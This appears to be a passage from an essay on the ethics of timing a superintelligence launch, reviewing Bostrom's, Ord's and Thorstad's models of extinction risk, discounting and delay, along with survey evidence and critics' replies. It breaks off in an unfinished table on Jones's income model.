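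The utopia version guaranteed humanity's recovery as well as a wonderful future. Some people who saw the standard wording may have chosen the first gap because they doubted that humanity would recover, which would be reasonable. But with both guaranteed, 23 per cent of the British group and 33 per cent of the Americans still chose the first gap. Anyone who holds the total view should choose the second, so these people either misunderstood the question or value something other than the sum of all lives.

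Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked about priority as well as severity in five newer studies, run between 2022 and 2024 and reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In one American sample of 185 people, 69 per cent said extinction within about a century would be bad, as did 66 per cent of another of 251 people and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants. Between 6 and 10 per cent of each group thought it would be good.

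In the first American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Like the survey about government effort, this question did not require people to choose between issues. When the second sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

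The median American in the first sample put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. Someone who counts extinction as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives would set a far lower threshold.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, one group first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then answered the same question about human extinction, and their median answer was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. But when both groups divided limited resources between extinction and five current problems, on a scale from −3 to +3, the first group averaged 0.64 and the control group 0.54, a difference that could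 easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 American participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most of the trained participants could do the practice problems, but their priorities were almost identical to the control group's. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the control group.

The control groups give some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Their average answer leaned towards extinction prevention in the first experiment (0.54) and towards current problems in the second (−0.68), although both samples were American and came from the same recruitment website two months apart. The questions were in a different order in the two experiments, which may have affected the answers more than either lesson did.

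### Ten trillion lives a second

Parfit compared extinction with a war that humanity survives, and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) compared it with a delay in spreading through space. Bostrom pointed out that stars are already burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so each year of delay means fewer such lives. On the total view this is a loss, even though nobody dies.

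Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to have about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, 10²³ could live there at once. If each life lasted about a century, that would be 10²³ lives per century. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means losing more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives, about a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

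The figure is much larger if computers can support human minds. Bostrom assumed that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸. On this estimate, each second of delay means roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, although these numbers seem at first to give people who fear a late singularity an overwhelming case for speed. He reasoned that a civilisation that starts late loses only a small part of the future it would lose entirely by never starting.

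His exchange rate between the two follows from a short calculation. Let *T* be the number of years that the future in space would last if it began on time, *v* the value of each year, and *p* the probability that an existential catastrophe prevents it. The expected value is

(1 − *p*)*vT*.

Now suppose that a delay of *d* years would reduce the probability of catastrophe by Δ. The expected value becomes

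(1 − *p* + Δ)*v*(*T* − *d*).

The two are equal when

*d* = *T*Δ / (1 − *p* + Δ).

The denominator can't exceed 1, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. Reducing extinction risk by Δ therefore justifies a delay of at least *T*Δ years. If *T* is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the justified delay is at least ten million years.

The value of each year, *v*, cancels out, so the exchange rate is the same whether a second of delay loses ten trillion lives or 10²⁹. Someone who thinks that simulated people are impossible should therefore reach the same conclusion. The exchange rate depends on how long the future lasts. The eighty-year wait that Bostrom discussed in 2002 is less than a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. On the total view, people should accept that wait in return for reducing the risk by eight in a hundred million.

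Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four". He thought that many people with other values should agree, including those who care about character, relationships or beauty, as long as they add up value across people and do not discount future value. The rest of his essay considers someone who cares mainly about people alive now, for whom speed matters more.

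Delay is still a loss on the total view, so the calculation above supports a delay only if the delay reduces risk. It would give no reason to accept a ten-year pause that made nobody safer. Whether a particular delay would reduce risk is a separate, factual question.

### When progress brings the end closer

In Bostrom's calculation, the future ends on a fixed date, because stars burn at the same rate whatever people do. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what happens if progress moves that date. He imagines a burst of activity that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals one year ahead of where they would have been.

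An invented five-year future illustrates his answer. In it, life is worth 1 unit in the first year and improves by 1 unit each year.

| Case | Value in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year earlier | 2, 3, 4, 5, 0 | 14 |

In the second case, people exchange a year at the lowest level for one at the highest. In the third, they skip the first year without gaining another. Every remaining year is better than the same calendar year would have been, but the total is smaller.

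An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date no matter how advanced people were. But faster progress would bring the end closer if someone eventually invents a cheap weapon that destroys humanity, or if people exhaust their resources. Ord does not say which ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad. He notes, however, that natural extinction risk is probably below one in a thousand per century and that progress appears to be creating larger risks.

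He also suggests a way to defend the case for progress. If a present year is worth 1 unit and the last years would be ten times as good, moving everything forward by a year gains 9 units if the end date is fixed and loses 1 unit if the end moves too. If *f* is the probability that the date is fixed, the advance is worthwhile when 9*f* exceeds 1 − *f*, or when *f* is above 10 per cent. An optimist about the distant future can therefore favour faster progress while believing that human inventions will probably end humanity.

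*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a discussion on the Progress Forum, gives another answer. It cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that richer societies can spend more on safety and that faster growth may shorten a dangerous period. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of risk. A *state risk* lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as a nuclear stand-off, so getting out sooner helps. A *transition risk* comes from a particular step, such as building the first superintelligence, and taking that step earlier doesn't make it safer.

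A late singularity does not fit Ord's thought experiment exactly, because one technology can arrive late while other kinds of progress continue. This may even be an advantage. Ord considers *differential progress*, which means speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, and says that it might favour moral and institutional progress and perhaps a delay in technology. Each year of delay is a gain if the singularity would kill everyone, but it leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer if the singularity would protect humanity from them.

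### Adding, discounting and the worth of the future

The case for putting extinction first assumes that the value of good lives adds up, that later lives count as much as earlier ones, that the future would be good overall, and that people can lastingly reduce the risk. People have challenged all four assumptions.

Many people doubt that there is any moral reason to create a happy person. In Schubert and colleagues' first study, 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. *Do not go gentle*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, discusses the Asymmetry, the principle that adding miserable lives makes an outcome worse but adding happy ones does not make it better. If this is correct, the absence of 10¹⁶ happy lives is no loss in itself. The total view also leads to what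 Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

A defender can reply that extinction may be an enormous loss even on less demanding views. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve showing the value of humanity at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. The height of the curve could be the average well-being of the people alive at that moment. Extra people would then add nothing in themselves, but a longer future would still have a larger area. The reply doesn't work against the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. On that view, extinction loses value only if later people would have raised the average.

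Some evidence also suggests that people value the survival of humanity for its own sake. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that participants preferred a long future with few people alive at a time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. Someone with that preference could rank extinction first without accepting the total view.

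The second assumption rules out a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than a present one. At a rate of even 1 per cent, a constant stream of value that lasts forever is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about one year, instead of the ten million years it justifies without discounting.

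Economists have good reasons to discount future money, because people can invest money and because an extra pound matters less to someone who is rich. Ord argues that neither reason applies to well-being itself. He also rejects simple impatience as a reason to discount well-being, citing evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

Some philosophers defend discounting by arguing that people owe more to those close to them. This may justify favouring one's grandchildren over strangers, but it's a poor reason for a constant discount rate. People living in the years 3000 and 4000 are equally strangers to anyone alive today, yet a rate of 1 per cent a year gives the earlier group about 20,000 times as much weight.

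Bostrom considered it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living. Most people think that present lives are, and a civilisation that can settle other galaxies could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who writes about suffering, believes that no resources should go to preventing human extinction and that more should go to reducing extreme suffering and violence. He also lists surveillance, and the loss of freedom it may bring, among the possible harms of trying to prevent extinction. Bostrom's supporters, who also want to avoid a permanent tyranny, can agree that this is a danger.

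If the future's expected value is negative, reducing the risk of extinction makes the expected outcome worse. If that value is positive but small, the amount of delay worth accepting for a given reduction in extinction risk stays the same, because delay and extinction are both losses from the same future. But saving that future becomes less valuable relative to present causes such as curing disease. A moderate pessimist could therefore still rank extinction above delay while giving both a lower priority.

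### Whether a reduction in risk lasts

Under Bostrom's exchange rate, a one-percentage-point increase in humanity's chance of survival is worth 1 per cent of a billion years. That is correct only if humanity survives one danger and then all the others. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts something close to the total view for the sake of argument but questions this assumption.

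He distinguishes the risk in each period from the cumulative risk over many periods. If *r* is the risk of extinction in each century, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

Several people who work on existential risk estimate it at between 15 and 20 per cent for this century. If it stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity would have an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a one-in-five-billion chance of surviving a hundred. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years would require a risk below two in a million in every century. People now alive can perhaps reduce the risk in their own century and the next few, but they have little control over it in the other ten million centuries.

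This greatly changes the exchange rate. Suppose people reduce this century's extinction risk by one percentage point, and the risk in every later century is *r*. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is 1/*r* centuries, including the present one. The reduction therefore adds an expected 0.01/*r* centuries, or 1/*r* years.

| Risk in each later century | Expected future if humanity survives this century | Expected gain from one percentage point now |
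|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 100 million years | 1 million years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Only the last row reproduces Bostrom's ten million years. In the first row, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies a delay of only about five years, so people who dread a late singularity could accept the total view and still object to a twenty-year pause.

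Thorstad also applies the point to a comparison with other good causes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that achieves a relative reduction of 1 per cent in the risk of biological extinction in every century. On their highest estimates of that risk, the programme saves a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. If the total risk from all sources is 20 per cent per century and the programme works only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100. If the total risk is 1 per cent per century, the programme still costs less than that on the highest estimates of biological risk, but not on the lower ones.

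Thorstad points out that a high danger of extinction can weaken the case for working to prevent it. If the danger stays high, humanity will probably die in a later catastrophe even if it survives this century, so saving it now achieves less. People often cite high estimates of the danger to support this work, but those estimates strengthen the case only when there is reason to think that the danger will pass.

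Those who put extinction first usually accept the *Time of Perils* hypothesis, which Ord supports in *The Precipice*. It holds that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, reducing it by one percentage point now adds about a million years to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis, partly because every generation would have to keep the risk that low for so long. Each would have to take precautions that mostly benefited later generations, and none could punish its successors for being careless.

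A defender doesn't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose someone gives this a probability of only 1 per cent and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent forever. A percentage point of safety is still worth about 10,000 years in expectation, nearly all of it from the unlikely case in which the danger passes. This is a good reply for anyone willing to accept expected value in every case. Others think it unreasonable to let a small chance of an enormous benefit decide everything, and they may see the 10,000 years as a reason to distrust the method.

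Thorstad's remaining objection is to the estimated number of future people. Estimates such as 10¹⁶ assume that the population will stay near a billion or more for as long as the Earth can support it. Demographers instead expect it to peak by about 2100 and then decline, because families are having fewer children. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

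Such a decline could reverse Parfit's comparison. If fertility stays below replacement level after a war, the number of future births is roughly proportional to the number of survivors. A war that kills 99 per cent of people also prevents about 99 per cent of future lives, so the gap between peace and that war is about 99 times as large as the gap between that war and one that kills everyone. Most participants in the experiments also judged the first gap to be larger, though probably not for this reason.

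Survivors of such a war might have larger families, and nobody can forecast fertility over thousands of years. Groups that have many children may also become a larger share of the population, or technology may make children easier to raise. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline. His evidence makes the largest estimates look doubtful, but it doesn't rule out a later recovery.

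Settling space could restore the large numbers, though less easily than Bostrom's figures suggest. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on humanity's survival over the next thousand years with spending it on a guaranteed gain of 10,000 years of healthy life. If people later spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on survival is better as long as extinction risk stays below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad instead assumes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill before its people move on to another star five light years away, which lowers the limit to about 0.15 per cent per century.

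Digital minds might not have this problem, because their makers could design them to want to multiply. Thorstad observes that anyone who values very large populations may therefore have reason to protect digital minds even at the expense of future humans.

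## Why counting only people alive now makes delay costly

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would deprive most of these people of the chance of a much longer life. On the total view this loss is small, because cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. If only people already alive count, losing 62 million of the world's 8 billion people is about as bad, on average, as a 0.8 per cent chance of losing everyone. The same cut in extinction risk would then justify waiting only about fifteen months, by this rough estimate.

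Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the 2009 summit, argued for speed in his essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). He later reversed his position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI because they think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even they seem to want humanity to build one eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Someone could reverse their position this way without changing their values, because if a launch would kill everyone, hurrying would not save the people who now die each day.

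### Old age against extinction

In the second half of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view. What she should do depends on whether anyone now alive will live long enough to benefit when humanity settles space.

Suppose nobody alive now will live long enough to use much of the resources in space. Extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the 6 billion people alive when Bostrom was writing, or 240 billion years of life in all. He thought this a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who counts only people alive now would consider preventing it very important, but not so important that it overrides everything else. Which cause they chose would depend partly on where they could contribute most.

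The answer changes if some living people might survive that long. Bostrom thought it hard to justify a probability below 1 per cent, since forecasts about technology have often been wrong. A 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation if every year counts equally, though he wasn't sure that it does. Extra money soon stops making people much happier, and Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why those would lose their value in the same way.

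On these assumptions, a catastrophe could kill everyone before the good future arrives, or people alive now could die of old age before then even if humanity survives. Someone who counts only those people therefore has to balance safety against speed, unlike someone who holds the total view. Bostrom concluded that she should put some emphasis on speed, but he did not say how much.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

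Bostrom's 2026 working paper quantifies this balance. Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The heart patient will soon die without the operation, whereas a healthy person gains nothing by pulling the trigger. The patient may reasonably accept a high risk of dying in surgery in return for many more years of life, or she may wait a little if a better surgeon is on the way.

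Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. He assumes that with it, medicine would lower everyone's risk of death to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, the average person would live for about another 1,400 years.

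Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any *x* below about 97 per cent. At a risk of exactly 97 per cent, life expectancy after the decision would be 42 years, two more than without a launch. But this average describes hardly anyone's life. In 97 cases out of 100 everyone would die immediately, and in the other three most people would live for centuries.

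The general formula allows for the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly probability of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the yearly probability after a successful one. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

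*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁ / (*q*₁*m*₀).

The table gives the highest risk that meets this condition.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the threshold is about a 33 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who doubts that medicine will defeat ageing can reach the higher thresholds only by expecting a very large improvement in the quality of life.

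In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a reader that the 97 per cent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy on the model's assumptions. He does not offer it as an acceptable risk, and he draws no policy from the calculations alone. The analysis leaves out future generations and what Bostrom calls "arcane" matters, including digital minds with moral status, aliens, and the possibility that people live in a simulation. He told another reader that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view.

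### How long to wait for a safer launch

People can also launch later, once researchers have made the system safer, but some of those now alive will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and people's expected years of life are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

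The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years after it, for those who survive both the wait and the launch itself. The total is greatest at

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this comes out negative. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) and then launch.

Suppose the risk from a launch is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2 per cent of people lose a very long life because of the wait. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points, and only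 about 1.25 per cent of people lose a long life because of the wait. The best wait is then more than nine years.

The next table shows some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the risk at which waiting longer stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Launch once risk is down to |
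|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 17 years | 93% |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

(For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years. A reader who recalculated it found that this was a misprint for 31.4.)

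Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes almost all the risk and a longer one adds little. If it is very slow, people keep dying while the launch hardly gets any safer, so those still alive do better to launch early, even when the risk is very high. The best wait is longest when progress is between these extremes. But if the starting risk is 99 per cent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

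The short waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate, which with a life expectancy of 40 years implies that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the population a year, because most people are far from old age. The decision to wait another year depends on the current death rate, since anyone who survives the wait can have the same long life afterwards. With the actual rate in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. The people now alive would age during those years and die at a higher rate, but even at 1 per cent a year the best wait is more than eight years. A substantial yearly risk of nuclear war or some other disaster would shorten the wait.

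### Impatience, better lives and caution

The 97 per cent threshold also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom tests this by adding a discount rate for pure impatience. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never therefore falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. Discounting also generally lengthens the best wait, which rises from eight months to 2.6 years when the starting risk is 20 per cent and yearly progress is 10 per cent.

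If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, that 2.6-year wait disappears. Further improvements matter less and less, because once the later life is worth far more than the present one, the probability of reaching it is almost all that matters, and making it a thousand times better changes little.

A large enough improvement in the quality of life also reverses the effect of impatience. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If life gets longer but no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries count for less. If life also becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

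People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. He therefore tries a utility function in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This lengthens the wait from zero to 1.1 years for the 20 per cent risk, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years for the 50 per cent risk.

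Bostrom concludes that this sort of caution does not radically alter the picture, but the function he uses models only mild caution. Someone who followed it would refuse the coin toss, yet would accept almost a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their discounted future life. When safety improves by a tenth each year, such people still launch at a risk of roughly one in five. A function that better matched people's dislike of gambling with their lives might give much longer waits.

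### A fast approach and a short pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into the time until developers have a system capable enough to launch and a deliberate pause before they launch it. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for almost four months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

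Suppose the system is five years away and the risk, now 20 per cent, falls by a tenth each year until then. The best pause is less than four months. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan would be the one Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years.

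The advice depends on rapid progress at the start of the pause, and on whether anyone would pause at all. If the finished system is hard to understand, or if competitors would overtake a developer who paused, hurrying to build the system only brings a dangerous launch closer. Bostrom says the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their rivals. That lead could allow a four-month pause, but probably not one of 1.3 years.

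Bostrom also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five. These tests do little to distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but repeated failures are a strong warning. If nobody knows how risky the system that is five years away will be, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In some of his other scenarios, testing shortens the pause, because a run of passes gives people a reason to go ahead.

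Fewer people would die during a delay if ordinary medicine improved, so a longer pause would be justified. In one scenario, where a system is ready now and carries an 80 per cent risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. It rises to 18 years if death rates fall beforehand to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, and drops to 2.6 years if death rates double. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although the best pause depends so much on it. In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine or cryonics would justify waiting longer. But he said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though present methods may already preserve people well enough. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical progress, which is another reason for any pause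 to come late.

### The old, the sick and the poor

An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. A 90-year-old will probably not live through a ten-year pause, while a 20-year-old almost certainly will. People who are seriously ill, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a position known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that the best launch date is probably earlier on this view.

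Who deserves extra weight depends on what makes someone badly off. It is the old if what matters is having few years left, and the young if what matters is having lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A boy of 10 and a man of 20 have the same disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let whoever gets it live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the boy has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

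Another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The young would then lose a great deal if a launch failed and the old would gain little if it succeeded, so the best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom thinks people find this view plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

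The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but its support for an early launch is less clear. People so unwilling to give up a month for better health may also be unwilling to risk all the time they have left, though they might choose differently if offered centuries of life.

Bostrom accepts that worry about their grandchildren would give many old people a reason to prefer a later launch. But the young love their parents and grandparents too, which gives them a reason to prefer an earlier one, and he suspects that the two effects roughly cancel out.

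### What people want, and who decides

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in these models. If an average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, Häggström expects they would think the question mad rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. This is his guess, not a survey result. If he is right, a planner who launched AI for these people's benefit would be overruling them.

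Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too demanding, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. The surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, because a heart patient decides for herself and risks only her own life.

Jan Kulveit had raised a similar point in the online discussion, saying that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that one can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a developer may launch without asking anyone. A majority vote wouldn't completely solve the problem either. A vote to launch would expose the minority to a risk they had rejected, and a vote to wait would mean that some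 people who wanted to take the risk died of old age.

Kulveit added that ordinary people want things that a count of good years of life leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that some people want humanity to continue for its own sake, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

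Oliver Habryka called the underlying moral view "deeply sociopathic" and asked what it would have implied for earlier generations. If a medieval alchemist had made an elixir with a 4 per cent chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 more years and a 96 per cent chance of killing them all, then by the simple model's standard they should have drunk it, and almost certainly nobody would be here today. In response to Habryka's wider criticism, Bostrom said that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. He added that philosophers often explore a view's implications without endorsing it. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

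Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and 10 per cent yearly progress in reducing it, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years. These people's life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to about 6 per cent. The experiments in which people preferred a long future for humanity suggest that many would make some sacrifice of this kind, although they don't show how large it would be.

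Häggström suspects that Bostrom has given himself a way to disown his conclusions. If anyone calls them reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery analogy and the nautical motto without the qualifications. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

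In the models, a successful launch lengthens everyone's life. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to about one in 80,000. Bostrom considers how the launch date affects different groups, but leaves out broader questions about who would share in the benefits.

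With less extreme inequality, a risk to everyone can be acceptable under the model even if only a few people benefit, because the model averages years of life regardless of who gets them. If one person in a hundred got the long life and nobody else gained anything, the average would be 53.6 years and the model's threshold would be about 25 per cent. The other 99 would then face a one-in-four chance of immediate death solely for that one person's benefit.

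Another commenter raised a similar objection in response to a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The commenter imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this has the same value as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find such a launch horrifying, but anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the gamble with everyone's lives even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

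Bostrom replied again that the simple model leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery also guarantees that some people will be far better off than others, while in the original gamble everyone lives or dies together. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but a sum of expected years leaves them out, so they also count against relying on such a sum to choose a launch date.

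Other commenters said that the models omit outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. The medicine that could give people 1,400 good years could also prolong their suffering for that long. Even a small probability of this would lower the acceptable risk of a launch. A launch with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 20 per cent chance of a long and happy life easily passes the simple test. But if half of that 20 per cent led instead to lives as bad as the others were good, the expected benefit would be zero, and people would be better off keeping their 40 years.

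### Sums that include humanity or income

Most earlier work on the timing of risky technology isn't limited to people alive now. In a minimal model that Binder published in 2021, waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to other extinction risks. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of that background risk. Bostrom's own timing model uses nearly the same rule, but with the yearly death rate in place of the yearly extinction risk.

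The best wait before launch depends heavily on whether the calculation uses the death rate of people now alive or the background risk of extinction. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. With a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, the best wait is eight months. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, an invented figure, it is about 29 years. Two people who agree on every probability here could still disagree by almost three decades because one wants to save the people now alive and the other wants to save humanity.

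In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers income as well as survival. In his model, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life at today's income scores 6 points, where 0 is no better than being dead. The planner wants to stop the AI when the probability of survival multiplied by the score people have reached is highest.

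| Value of becoming richer | Best time to run the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
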